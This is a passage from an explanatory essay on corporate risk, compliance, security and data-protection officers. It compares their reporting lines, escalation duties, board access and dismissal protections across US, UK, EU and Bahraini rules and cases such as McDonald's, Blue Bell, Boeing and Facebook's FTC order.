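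The law applies this test only to DPOs, but it is useful for other posts. HHS OIG similarly says that compliance officers should not be responsible for delivering care or submitting claims. Many CISOs would struggle to pass the test, since nearly 30% of those in the IANS survey run some part of IT themselves, such as operations or networks. Having such a CISO report to the chief executive instead of the CIO would solve only part of the problem, because the CISO would still be checking systems run by their own staff.

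### The board, with or without an executive

An officer who reported only to the board would have nothing to fear from any one manager. But directors meet only a few times a year, so they cannot settle day-to-day disputes, such as whether the trading desk must hand over its figures. HHS OIG allows a compliance officer to report to the board alone. Bank regulators have preferred two reporting lines for the CRO, though the American and British versions differ.

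The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (12 CFR 252.33) is a binding US rule. It requires a bank holding company, which is a company that owns banks, to have a chief risk officer (CRO) if its assets average $100 billion or more. The CRO "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The risk committee must be an independent committee of the board with no other function. Its chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must meet and receive the CRO's reports at least quarterly.

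In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addresses the same questions in guidance, which firms apply according to their size and complexity. It gives banks and insurers in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London market, as examples of firms that should have a CRO. Under the FCA's *SYSC 21 Risk control*, the CRO is accountable primarily to the governing body, normally the board. The FCA accepts that the CRO will also need to report to an executive "for operational purposes", and expects this to be the chief executive, the finance chief or another executive director. The governing body also has a say in the CRO's pay and removal.

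The American rule gives the two reporting lines equal weight and specifies whom the CRO reports to on each. The British guidance puts the board first and gives the firm some choice over which executive the CRO reports to. A British bank may therefore put its CRO under a finance chief who has promised investors a certain profit, and the directors would then have to notice if the CRO's reports became less critical. An American bank large enough to be covered by the rule cannot have the CRO report to the finance chief instead of the chief executive.

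The American arrangement has its own conflict. The CRO must report deficiencies in risk management to the committee and also resolve them promptly. If the CRO reports a faulty set of lending limits to the directors in March and it is still faulty in June, he has to admit to a delay that is partly his own fault, and may be tempted to play it down. Having two reporting lines does not remove that temptation. The directors need internal audit, or someone else outside the CRO's department, to tell them whether the limits now work.

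In December 2025 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its risk-governance guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, so that they would apply to fewer banks. As Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* points out, the Federal Reserve's separate standards may still apply to firms with $100 billion or more, and the OCC says it expects the banks it releases to continue managing risk well. A bank released from the OCC's guidelines might therefore still have to keep its CRO reporting to the risk committee.

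A dual line is most useful when the two superiors disagree. A chief executive might, for example, tell the CRO to hold back a warning until after the annual results. The CRO of a large American bank could cite the legal duty to report emerging risks to the risk committee. A British CRO could point out that the reporting line to the board takes priority. A CISO with a dotted line to the audit committee could rely only on what the company had chosen to put in writing.

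## What must a risk officer escalate, to whom and how fast?

When a rule specifies what a risk officer must escalate, to whom and by when, the officer can refuse to withhold a warning without accusing anyone. Many firms have vaguer rules, such as that the officer will "raise significant concerns promptly", which leave the officer and their superior to argue about what is significant, who should be told and how soon.

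A complete escalation duty has five parts:

- the trigger, which is the event or belief that starts the duty;
- the recipient;
- the deadline;
- the record, which lets somebody check later who knew what and when;
- the next step, which the officer takes if the recipient does nothing.

None of these four legal duties has all five.

| | American bank CRO | New York CISO | Lawyer for a US public company | British money-laundering reporting officer |
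|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deficiencies in risk management; emerging risks | Material cybersecurity issues | Credible evidence of a material violation of law | Knowledge or suspicion of money laundering, or reasonable grounds for it, after a colleague's report |
| Recipient | The board's risk committee | The board, one of its committees or senior officers | The chief legal officer, alone or with the chief executive | The National Crime Agency |
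| Deadline | None for a single item; regular reports at least quarterly | "Timely" | "Forthwith" | As soon as is practicable |
| Record | The committee documents its proceedings | An annual written report | Optional | None in the section that creates the offence |
| Next step | None | None | The audit committee, other independent directors or the full board | Not needed, since the matter has already left the firm |

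### Bank risk officers and New York's security chiefs

The Federal Reserve rule requires a CRO to report risk-management deficiencies and emerging risks. A deficiency, such as a lending limit that nobody has been monitoring, is fairly easy to recognise, but an emerging risk is harder, and the rule does not define it. The rule also sets no deadline for reporting a single item. A CRO who discovers a problem the week after a quarterly meeting could perhaps wait almost three months to report it, although the committee must meet more often if needed.

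The committee must keep full records of its proceedings, including its decisions on risk. These minutes protect a CRO whose warning the directors ignored, but they don't reveal warnings that the CRO never raised.

New York State's rule for chief information security officers (CISOs) covers organisations that operate under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. The state's financial regulator adopted the current version on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2023). Under section 500.4 of title 23 of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Cybersecurity governance*, the CISO must make "timely" reports about material cybersecurity issues to the "senior governing body or senior officer(s)". A significant attack would count as such an issue, and so would a significant change in the firm's security programme. The regulations define the senior governing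 body as the board or an appropriate committee of it, or the responsible senior officers if a firm has neither.

Because of the word "or", a CISO who discovers a serious intrusion on Monday and tells a senior officer on Tuesday seems to have complied, even if the directors hear nothing for months. The CISO's routine report is more certain to reach the directors, because it must go to the senior governing body in writing at least once a year and cannot go to a senior officer instead. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations list several subjects for this annual report, including the period's material cybersecurity events and the plans for fixing material inadequacies.

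The deadlines for telling the regulator are much tighter. ComplianceForge, a compliance vendor and secondary source for the rule, gives them as 72 hours for a cybersecurity incident and 24 hours for an extortion payment. A firm could therefore have to notify the state within three days while its CISO has no fixed deadline for telling the board. The vendor also describes an annual filing, due by 15 April, in which the CISO and the highest-ranking executive certify that the firm materially complies or acknowledge that it does not. This gives the CISO some leverage over an executive who ignores a warning, because the filing also needs the CISO's signature.

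### Lawyers who must go over a superior's head

The most carefully designed of the four duties applies to lawyers, who, like risk officers, must bring bad news to the people who employ them. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American public companies disclose to investors, to make lawyers report evidence of wrongdoing "up-the-ladder" within the company. The resulting rule, Part 205 (Securities and Exchange Commission, 2012), dates from 2003. A copy on CustomsMobile, checked in May 2025, still has the same wording for the step of reporting to the audit committee.

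Suppose a company lawyer is helping to prepare a filing for the SEC and finds that the sales department has counted orders that customers can still cancel. The duty then works like this:

1. The lawyer decides whether there is credible evidence of a material violation. The test is whether a prudent and competent lawyer could reasonably fail to conclude that a violation is likely, so it is no defence that this particular lawyer was relaxed about it.
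2. The lawyer reports the evidence "forthwith" to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive.
3. The chief legal officer makes inquiries and tells the lawyer the outcome. Unless the chief legal officer reasonably believes that there is no violation, the company must take appropriate steps.
4. If the lawyer does not reasonably believe that an appropriate response has come within a reasonable time, the lawyer must take the evidence to the audit committee. A company without an audit committee must have another body of independent directors hear it, or failing that the full board.
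5. If the directors also fail to respond properly, the lawyer must explain to them why the response is inadequate.

A lawyer can go straight to the directors if the lawyer reasonably believes that telling the chief legal officer and the chief executive would be futile, such as when both are involved in the scheme. The lawyer may also disclose confidential information to the SEC without the company's consent, for example to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury, but is only required to report within the company.

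Much depends on what counts as an appropriate response. The company can satisfy the lawyer that there was no violation, stop the violation and repair the damage, or, with the directors' consent, hire another lawyer who advises that it has a "colorable" (arguable) defence. The last option is a low bar for a company that has just heard it may be breaking the law. But because the directors had to consent, they at least know that there is something to defend.

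A junior lawyer can discharge the duty by telling a supervising lawyer, who then takes it over. The warning can get lost at this extra step, but the junior lawyer may take it further if the supervisor seems to have failed in that duty. A company may also set up a special committee of directors to receive these reports. A lawyer who reports to the committee does not have to assess its response.

Part 205 does not require a written record, and a lawyer can report by telephone. But the lawyer may use a record made at the time to defend his or her conduct, and the penalties are a good reason to keep one. The SEC can seek civil penalties, censure the lawyer or permanently bar the lawyer from practising before it. Investors cannot sue under the rule.

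### An officer who must report outside the firm

In Britain, certain businesses nominate an officer, known in the trade as the money-laundering reporting officer, to receive colleagues' suspicions about money laundering. Under section 331 in *Part 7 Money Laundering* of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the officer commits a crime by failing to pass on what the law requires to the National Crime Agency as soon as is practicable. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both, according to *Failing to report (nominated officer)*, the Gambling Commission's advice page for betting and gaming firms.

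An officer who suspected nothing still commits the offence if there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. But the offence applies only if the information reached the officer through a colleague's formal disclosure and identifies the launderer or the property, or is likely to help identify either. An officer with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and a court must consider whether the officer followed approved guidance.

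Since the report goes to a public agency, the chief executive cannot tone it down, and the officer does not have to judge whether the directors responded well. The drawback is that an officer who faces prison for staying silent, and much less for reporting too readily, has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, which the agency then has to sort. This duty would suit a disagreement over a bank's lending limits rather badly, but it suits money laundering because the suspicion usually concerns a customer, and a criminal investigator can act on it without understanding how the firm works.

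### The McDonald's decision

Most officers in American companies are not subject to a statute of this kind. In Delaware, whose law governs McDonald's and many other American companies, courts had long held that directors owe a duty of oversight. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) was the first decision in which the state's Court of Chancery explicitly extended that duty to officers.

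The defendant was David Fairhurst, head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Stockholders sued him on the company's behalf, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. More than a dozen workers filed complaints with a federal agency in October 2016, and employees walked out in over thirty cities later that month. More complaints followed in May 2018, and a ten-city strike that September. The first report to the directors about these complaints that the opinion describes is a January 2019 memorandum by the company's top lawyer. The stockholders also alleged that Fairhurst had harassed employees himself. The judge ruled that the case could go ahead, though at that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true.

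Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them the information they need, and that when they see a warning sign they must "address or report upward". He reasoned that officers work in the business every day and are far better placed to spot trouble than directors who meet a few times a year. Officers are also the company's agents, and an agent must tell the principal what the principal would want to know. A board could hardly accept an officer who said that reporting problems was not part of the job.

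The duty usually covers only an officer's own area. A head of sales does not have to build the financial reporting system, while a chief compliance officer probably has to watch the whole company. Laster made an exception for credible information that the company is breaking the law, which no officer may dismiss because it falls outside their area.

In one of his precedents, the director of safety at the airline Tower Air had allegedly told senior officers about aircraft maintenance problems and they had done nothing. A federal appeals court let the claim against those officers proceed because it could see no explanation for their inaction except bad faith. The court was "less sure" about their alleged failure to tell the directors, which the McDonald's decision makes easier to challenge.

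The duty requires less than Part 205, though. It has a trigger and a recipient, but no fixed deadline, required record or next step. The officer can also report to a more senior officer instead of the board. Fairhurst might therefore have met the duty to report upward by telling his superior, the chief executive Steve Easterbrook. Easterbrook was a close friend who attended the same drinking events, and the board later removed him over a prohibited relationship with an employee.

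Liability is also narrow, because a plaintiff must prove bad faith, such as consciously ignoring a warning sign, rather than just carelessness. Laster considered the argument that officers should face a stricter standard because they work full time, know more than directors and earn more. He preferred the usual arguments for leniency, including that judges assess business decisions with hindsight and that the threat of ruinous damages deters good people from taking the job. In March 2023 he dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) reports.

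Later that year, in *Segway v. Cai*, the same court considered an officer's oversight duty for the first time since McDonald's. The company accused its former president of ignoring trouble with customers and a rise in unpaid bills. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court of Chancery Emphasizes High Bar for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023) explains that the court dismissed the claim because the alleged facts did not support an inference of bad faith. The judge also corrected the "misimpression" that such claims are easier to bring against officers than against directors, according to Sidley's *Bad Things Can Happen to Corporations* (2024). So an officer can cite McDonald's to a superior who says that a warning is none of the board's business, but an officer who reports too late out of confusion or timidity will rarely be held liable.

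### Where to set the trigger

A vague escalation trigger lets bad news stay at the lower levels of a firm. McDonald's defined a "Tier 2" risk as one with the potential for sustained harm to the brand, finances or strategy, and a "Tier 1" risk as one critical to the company's mission and values. Laster recounts that a presentation to the board in September 2019, nearly three years after the first complaints, listed "Respectful Workplace" as a new risk at the top of Tier 2. The directors had already been discussing harassment for months, so the label probably caused no delay, but words like "critical" would have let an unwilling manager put off escalating the problem for a long time.

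A low escalation threshold, the obvious remedy, can send directors more reports than they can consider properly. Suppose a firm's security team logs 2,000 events a year, 10 of which matter to the directors, and the directors have time to consider 80 reports a year properly.

| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events reported | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Other events reported | 15% of 1,990, about 299 | 2% of 1,990, about 40 |
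| Total reports | 309 | 48 |
| Serious events the directors consider | 10 × 80/309, about 2.6 | 8 |

The higher threshold misses two serious events, but the directors still see three times as many serious events as they do under the low one. This assumes that the directors pick their 80 reports at random. If the officer ranks the reports first, the low threshold does far better, but the directors then depend on the officer's judgment, much as they would under a vague trigger. Directors may also stop reading the reports. Laster cites an earlier Delaware case about the drug maker Akorn, whose chief executive chaired the committee on quality and received its reports but never read them.

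New York's regulator changed what a CISO must escalate as it redrafted its cybersecurity rule. In the version that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit described, the CISO had to tell the senior governing body about "updates" to the firm's risk assessment and "major" cybersecurity events. BakerHostetler's *NYDFS Issues Revised Proposed Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation* quotes a later draft in which both had to be "significant". This excluded routine updates, but "significant" is, if anything, a lower bar for an attack than "major". The final text replaced updates to the risk assessment with changes to the security programme. It also let the CISO report to senior officers instead, which reduces the number of reports that reach the board.

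A numerical threshold avoids disputes over whether a loss is "material" or "significant". If any loss above $1 million must reach the risk committee within 24 hours, managers cannot claim to have misunderstood the rule. But a manager with a loss of $1.3 million can record it as two events of $650,000 each, or first estimate it at $950,000 and revise the figure after the committee meets. The policy can require managers to add related losses together, and can let the risk officer escalate anything below the threshold that looks wrong. Internal auditors can also compare the number of losses just below and just above the threshold. If they found forty losses between $900,000 and $1 million in a year, and five between $1 million and $1.1 million, they would have reason to check whether managers were splitting or understating losses to avoid escalation.

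Combining a numerical threshold with a judgement clause therefore seems better than using either alone. An officer who would rather not speak must still report when the threshold is crossed, and the clause covers events that nobody thought to measure. The judgement clause works best with an outside standard, such as the prudent lawyer of Part 205 or the "reasonable grounds" of the British act, because officers then cannot excuse their silence by saying they were not concerned.

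### Nobody escalates what nobody has noticed

An escalation duty starts only when somebody knows of the event. Suppose intruders spend 200 days inside a firm's systems before anyone notices. Cutting the escalation deadline from 72 hours to 24 would get the news to the directors two days sooner, while halving the time to detection would get it to them 100 days sooner. Firms may still focus on the deadline because they can change it by editing a policy, whereas better detection takes money and engineers' time.

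A duty that begins only when someone knows of a problem also gives people a reason not to look for one. The British offence depends on a colleague's disclosure, so the reporting officer is not liable under section 331 if the cashier says nothing. A lawyer's duty under Part 205 begins when the lawyer "becomes aware" of evidence. The Federal Reserve's rule addresses this more directly by requiring the bank to have systems for identifying risks as well as reporting them, and the CRO oversees their development. Laster similarly made the effort to build an information system a separate duty. BakerHostetler quotes New York's regulator as saying, in its answers to comments on the CISO rule, that a CISO should at the very least know what other people are doing on the security programme.

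Risk officers rely on other employees for much of what they need to know, and those employees have to think it safe to speak. When Fairhurst pulled a colleague onto his lap at a staff party in November 2018, over thirty employees saw it, several told the compliance department, and the board's audit committee was discussing it within about five weeks. The committee then learned of a December 2016 incident that nobody had reported to the compliance department. Former managers said that some staff feared retaliation if they complained to human resources, which Fairhurst ran. In 2019 the company set up a hotline, managed by an outside firm, for workers at franchised restaurants.

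## What does access to the board consist of?

Supervisors often deal with an officer's route to the directors in a phrase. The Basel Committee's *Principle 6* (2015) lists "access to the board" alongside stature, independence and resources as something a CRO should have. The phrase can cover five separate arrangements:

- scheduled reports, so that the subject comes up even when nobody is alarmed;
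- papers that other managers cannot edit;
- private sessions with the directors;
- a right to call the chair between meetings;
- a committee that can understand what the officer tells it.

An officer may have some of these without the others. A security chief with a slot at every board meeting may still have to send the slides through the CIO first.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

In two Delaware cases, shareholders alleged that the board had no system for hearing about the danger most likely to ruin the company. In both, the court was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, so it took the allegations as true.

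The ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, had five positive tests for the bacterium in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Managers knew the results, but the board's minutes for 2014 do not mention them (Strine, 2019, *Marchand v. Barnhill*). The directors did hear in April about a good report from the Texas environmental regulator, and in September that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On 13 February 2015 the company learned that Texas health officials had also found listeria in its products. The board met six days later but did not discuss the finding. The minutes first mention the problem on 25 February, two days after Blue Bell began a limited recall.

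Managers chose what to report to the directors at each meeting and reported the good news, so nobody had to lie.

Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, let the claim proceed. He held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system for monitoring and reporting the company's central compliance risks. Blue Bell's directors answered that regulators inspected the plants, that employees had safety manuals, and that managers regularly briefed the board on "operational issues". Strine gave the briefings little weight because managers at any company probably touch on operations at every board meeting.

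The duty is still light. A court asks whether the directors tried to set up a system, and does not examine how well it worked. Strine cites an earlier case where a company paid $50 million in fines after bank employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. Its directors won because they had put reporting procedures in place. A board can therefore satisfy Delaware law with a reporting channel that brings it very little information.

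Boeing had more formal arrangements than Blue Bell. Its chief ethics and compliance officer, Diana Sands, reported to both the chief executive and the board's audit committee, the kind of dual line that American bank rules require for a CRO. But Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that neither the audit committee's charter nor its yearly compliance updates covered aircraft safety. On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly forced the nose down. When Sands updated the committee on risk that December, she did not name product safety as a compliance risk for the year.

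Middle managers ran Boeing's main internal process for safety concerns, the Safety Review Board, and it had no link to the board of directors. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Some complaints like his reached senior management, but none reached the directors. The head of safety for Boeing's commercial aircraft division first presented to them in April 2019, after a second 737 MAX had crashed, in Ethiopia, and the US aviation regulator had grounded the fleet.

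Sands could reach the audit committee, but neither she nor the committee seems to have treated aircraft safety as their responsibility. Firms need to specify which risks an officer's access is for, or the officer may use it for something else. According to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, Boeing's directors later settled the case for that amount, so the shareholders' account was never tested at trial.

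### Scheduled reports

With a fixed place on the agenda, an officer does not have to decide each time whether a worry is serious enough to raise with the directors. The quarterly reports that the Federal Reserve requires from bank CROs and the annual reports that New York requires from CISOs serve this purpose. Some boards go further by choice. After the second 737 MAX crash, the Boeing director Arthur Collins reminded a colleague that when both of them were at the medical device maker Medtronic, every board meeting began with product quality and safety, before financial results.

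According to IANS Research's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), 95% of chief information security officers (CISOs) regularly update their boards, with 60% speaking to the full board and 35% only to a committee. They usually get about half an hour per update, or about two hours a year for a CISO who reports quarterly. The figures come from a study by IANS, Artico Search and the CAP Group, a firm that advises directors. IANS and Artico Search also ran the survey on CISOs' reporting lines.

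The study describes boards as mostly "listening" and "receiving", without examining what the threats mean for the business. SecurityBrief's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) adds that 15% of CISOs take part directly in setting strategy and 10% influence financial decisions. One director quoted in IANS Research's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026) had a clear picture of current risks but wanted to hear more about what was coming next.

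The study's figures on how often CISOs report deserve much more trust than its figures on directors' opinions. The first come from 663 CISOs in North America who answered a survey about pay and budgets, and the second from 17 directors. The 82% of directors who were satisfied with reports on regulation and the 47% who were satisfied with reports on evolving threats are presumably 14 and 8 people. Even if the 17 were a random sample of all directors, the 95% confidence interval around that 47% would run from about 23% to 72%. The finding that only 30% of boards have a strong, collaborative relationship with their CISO seems to rest on five directors.

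The three firms published the work themselves, and their announcement names no outside funder. All three sell services to CISOs or directors and would benefit if the two groups decided they needed to talk more.

"Regular" is also vague. BetaNews' *CISOs take on extra responsibilities*, an undated article about another survey, with comments from an Artico recruiter, reports that 47% of CISOs met their boards monthly or quarterly and 42% met them ad hoc, if at all. The difference from 95% may reflect a real improvement, but a CISO who sends one report a year could also fairly call that regular.

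### Papers, private sessions and telephone calls

Whoever edits a scheduled report last decides how candid it is. After the crash in Indonesia, Boeing's directors relied on messages from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. He waited a week to write, then told them that the 737 MAX fleet was safe, though Boeing was already revising the software. According to Zurn, a risk assessment Boeing carried out after the crash found an unacceptably high risk of catastrophic failure, but managers did not brief the board on the danger.

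Under a simple rule, the risk officer would send papers directly to whoever compiles the directors' documents, and the chief executive could attach a reply but not change the text. The directors would then get management's corrections and see any disagreement. If the chief executive and the officer must agree on a single text, the directors may get a compromise that neither fully believes.

Even with a written rule against editing, an officer can soften a paper in advance. Private sessions help because the directors can ask what the officer left out. They work best when they happen at every meeting. If the officer has to request one, the chief executive will infer that something is wrong, and a cautious officer will put off asking. If the other managers routinely leave the room every quarter, nobody can infer anything from it. Most of these sessions will be dull, and directors may be tempted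 to drop them to save time.

Neither arrangement helps with something that happens just after a meeting. If the directors meet every 13 weeks and a serious problem appears at a random time, the average wait for the next meeting is six and a half weeks, and the longest is 13. Boeing's board held its first call about the crash in Indonesia 25 days after the crash, and attendance was optional. The crash was not on the board's formal agenda until the regular meeting in December.

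The officer therefore needs to be able to telephone the chair of the board or of the relevant committee directly. This right is easy to write down but awkward to use, because an unscheduled call to the chair comes close to accusing the chief executive of not dealing with the matter. Calling is easier if the two already speak once a month, even when they have no specific issue to discuss. The chair also needs the power to act on the call, for example by summoning the committee. Otherwise the warning has to wait until the next meeting.

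### Directors who can follow the argument

In August 2011 Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an older aircraft with larger engines. According to three people present, the directors asked about the choice of engines, the schedule and the penalties in customers' contracts, but none asked how the new engines might affect safety. The larger engines turned out to tilt the nose up in flight, so Boeing added the software that was involved in both crashes. Nobody could expect a director to predict this, but an aircraft engineer on a safety committee might have asked how moving the engines would change the way the aircraft flew.

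The Federal Reserve requires one experienced member on a bank's risk committee, which is a rather modest demand. That member can ask the CRO good questions, but the other members may defer to the expert, and the committee loses its only expert if that member resigns. Expertise can also bring directors closer to the managers they supervise, because people who understand aircraft engines, for example, have often spent their careers making them.

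The officer also has to help the directors understand what is being reported, as Katz did with his imaginary trading screen. An officer who brings forty pages of scan results has met the duty to report, but the directors may know no more than before.

### Facebook's privacy committee

Access to the board is less useful when the chief executive can replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg was both chief executive and controlling shareholder of Facebook when it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2019. The FTC had sued Facebook in 2012 for misleading users about who could see their information, and now accused it of breaking the order that followed. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted a new order, which took effect in April 2020.

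The order created a privacy committee of independent directors, chosen by an independent nominating committee. In a statement by its majority, the FTC (2019) explained that removing a member for good-faith work on the committee would take two-thirds of the voting shares, more than Zuckerberg controlled. (The FTC's press release speaks instead of a supermajority of the board, but its fact sheet also refers to voting shares.)

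The company must also designate compliance officers to run its privacy programme. The privacy committee approves them, and according to the FTC's press release, only the committee can remove them. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the company is complying. An officer who disagrees with Zuckerberg about compliance must therefore either refuse to sign or sign a statement they think is false.

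An outside assessor checks Facebook's privacy programme. According to the FTC's fact sheet, the committee must meet the assessor every quarter, without management present, to hear about new or continuing privacy risks. The committee therefore hears from someone whose career does not depend on Facebook's managers. It can dismiss the assessor only with the FTC's approval.

Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) claimed that the agreement had already brought fundamental changes to the company. Two of the five FTC commissioners had voted against the agreement. According to *How Facebook's $5 Billion FTC Settlement Is Shaping Compliance*, they objected that the fine and remedies were too weak and that no individual was held liable.

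In May 2023 the FTC proposed a stricter order, alleging that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied. According to the FTC's summary, the assessor had identified "several gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, which FTC staff thought posed substantial risks to the public. But Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) points out that heavy redactions hide what the assessor actually found. EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, from a group of privacy campaigners, concludes that the 2020 order has been ineffective.

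Some of the FTC's other allegations provide little evidence about the privacy committee. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* describes coding errors that let children chat with people their parents had not approved, but Facebook had fixed those by July 2019. It also alleges that some app developers received users' data for longer than Facebook had promised, from 2018 until June 2020, about two months after the 2020 order took effect.

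The assessor's findings are better evidence, but they fit two opposite accounts. The assessor, an outsider, found serious problems and described them to people who could act, as the order intended. But those problems existed in a programme the committee had been overseeing. Choosing between the two accounts would require knowing what the assessor told the committee in private, when, and what the directors then did.

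The same proposal would require at least one committee member to have recent experience at a nonprofit organisation, in work such as protecting consumers' privacy. That would bring in a director less likely to share the managers' assumptions, although the company's own nominating committee would still choose that director.

Meta has contested the FTC's power to rewrite the order. In January 2025 the FTC ruled in its own favour (*Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025). An appeals court later revived Meta's separate legal challenge, and the two sides were still arguing in April 2026 over whether the FTC could reopen the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

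## What protects a risk officer, and what exposes one?

A risk officer with the right to call the chair of the risk committee may still not do so if the chief executive sets the officer's bonus. Regulators use four protections against this pressure, listed here from weakest to strongest, at least on paper: board approval of the officer's pay, board approval of removal, disclosure of a removal, and a legal bar on dismissing the officer for doing the job.

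Four sets of rules combine protection and exposure differently. The FCA's guidance covers chief risk officers in Britain, and the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018) binds banks there. In the United States, SEC rule 38a-1 requires each investment fund to name one chief compliance officer. Article 38(3) of the GDPR protects data protection officers across the European Union.

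| | CROs in Britain | Bank CROs in Bahrain | CCOs of US funds | DPOs in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The board or a committee approves it | The board's remuneration committee approves it | The board approves it, with a majority of the independent directors | Nothing specific |
| Removal | The board approves it; at many banks a majority of the non-executives should also agree | The board or its risk or audit committee approves it | The board approves it, with a majority of the independent directors | No board vote |
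| Disclosure | None | The public learns of the removal, and the central bank discusses the reasons | None | None |
| Reprisals | Discipline must not undermine a bank CRO's independence | None specified | Nobody may coerce, manipulate or mislead the CCO | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job |

### Pay and removal

Board approval of pay is a fairly weak protection because directors usually approve a figure that somebody else has proposed. If the chief executive offers the CRO a 2% rise and every other department head 8%, directors who see only the CRO's figure may well approve it. They need to see the other figures and form their own view of the CRO's work. Bahrain's rule helps them form that view by having the committee review the CRO's performance as well as the pay.

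A vote on removal gives a risk officer more protection, and how much depends on who votes. Suppose a bank has nine directors, three of them executives. If a simple majority is enough, the chief executive can remove the CRO with the three executive votes and two others. Under the procedure the FCA recommends for many banks, a majority of the six non-executives must also agree, so the chief executive has to persuade four of them. The FCA suggests the same double majority for other disciplinary sanctions, which stops a chief executive from using a formal reprimand to get around the vote.

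Under Rule 38a-1, a fund's CCO has to check the work of the investment adviser, the outside firm that normally manages the fund's money. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *The Board/CCO Relationship* explains that the rule gives the directors authority to hire and fire the CCO and to prevent the adviser from firing the CCO. The ban on coercing or misleading the CCO also applies to the adviser's employees. It covers misconduct that would never come to a vote, such as a portfolio manager giving the CCO false trading records.

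In *Mutual Fund Compliance Officer Independence and Corporate Governance*, Hoffman, Neill and Stovall (2008) surveyed compliance officers and fund directors and concluded that the rule was a positive step towards independence. The rule had given both groups more authority, so their approval is unsurprising. It does not show whether funds with more independent CCOs break the law less often.

### Disclosure

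Under Bahrain's rule, a bank that removes its CRO must disclose the removal publicly, but it has to discuss the reasons only with the central bank. A chief executive who wants the CRO gone therefore has to expect questions from both shareholders and the central bank. The discussion with the central bank is probably the more useful disclosure, since a bank will find it harder to give its supervisor a vague explanation than to publish one.

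The disclosure duty applies when a CRO "is removed", and a CRO who resigns under pressure has arguably not been removed. The board or one of its committees must still approve "other changes to the CRO position", so the directors at least should hear about the resignation.

British rules instead require a regulator to approve the new CRO at the banks, insurers and larger firms they cover, so a chief executive cannot simply install a friend. It is hard to tell how often this check stops an unsuitable appointment. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, interviewed about 5% of applicants for senior posts of all kinds and, by late 2020, had never formally rejected an applicant. But firms can withdraw an application before a decision, and some presumably did so after a hint that it would be rejected.

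### The legal bar on dismissal

The leading case on Article 38(3) is the CJEU's *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). LH became head of legal affairs at the German company Leistritz in January 2018 and its DPO in February. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal and data protection work. The judgment mentions no complaint about her work.

Under German law, a company that is required to have a DPO can dismiss the officer only for just cause, which means facts so serious that the company cannot reasonably be expected to wait until the notice period ends. This protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the post. The lower German courts held that a restructuring was not just cause. Leistritz appealed, and the Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allowed such a strict national rule.

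The CJEU held that Article 38(3) of the GDPR lets countries give data protection officers (DPOs) stronger protection, and did so again in the X-FAB case. The article covers any decision that ends a DPO's duties, puts the DPO at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, if the decision relates to the DPO's tasks. It protects outside contractors as well as employees. Countries may go further because the rest of the employment relationship is a matter of social policy, but they must still let a company dismiss a DPO who lacks the necessary professional qualities or does the job badly.

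Under the GDPR alone, LH would have had to argue that the restructuring was a pretext for punishing her, whereas under German law the company's motive is irrelevant. According to the judgment, a minority of German legal writers object that the stricter German rule puts economic pressure on a company to keep a DPO for a long time. A company that expects difficulty dismissing its DPO also has a reason to choose somebody who will cause no trouble.

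Enforcing the legal bar can also take years. LH received her notice in July 2018, and the CJEU ruled in June 2022. A board vote happens before the officer leaves, so a few sceptical directors may protect an officer who depends on the salary better than a good court case would.

### Weakening an officer without dismissal

A chief executive can avoid all these protections by leaving the officer in place and shrinking the job. Suppose a CRO has 20 analysts who can each review 50 large loans a year, and the bank makes 1,000 such loans. If the bank grows to 1,600 loans a year while a hiring freeze reduces the team to 16 analysts, they can review only 800, or half. The CRO's pay, title and reporting line are unchanged, and the directors have not voted on anything. Similarly, NASA's safety staff at Marshall shrank while the number of shuttle flights rose.

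Exclusion from meetings is even harder to see. An officer who first hears about a new product after its launch can only comment on it. The chief executive can also narrow the officer's remit, for example by moving responsibility for cyber risk to the technology chief and calling it a reorganisation.

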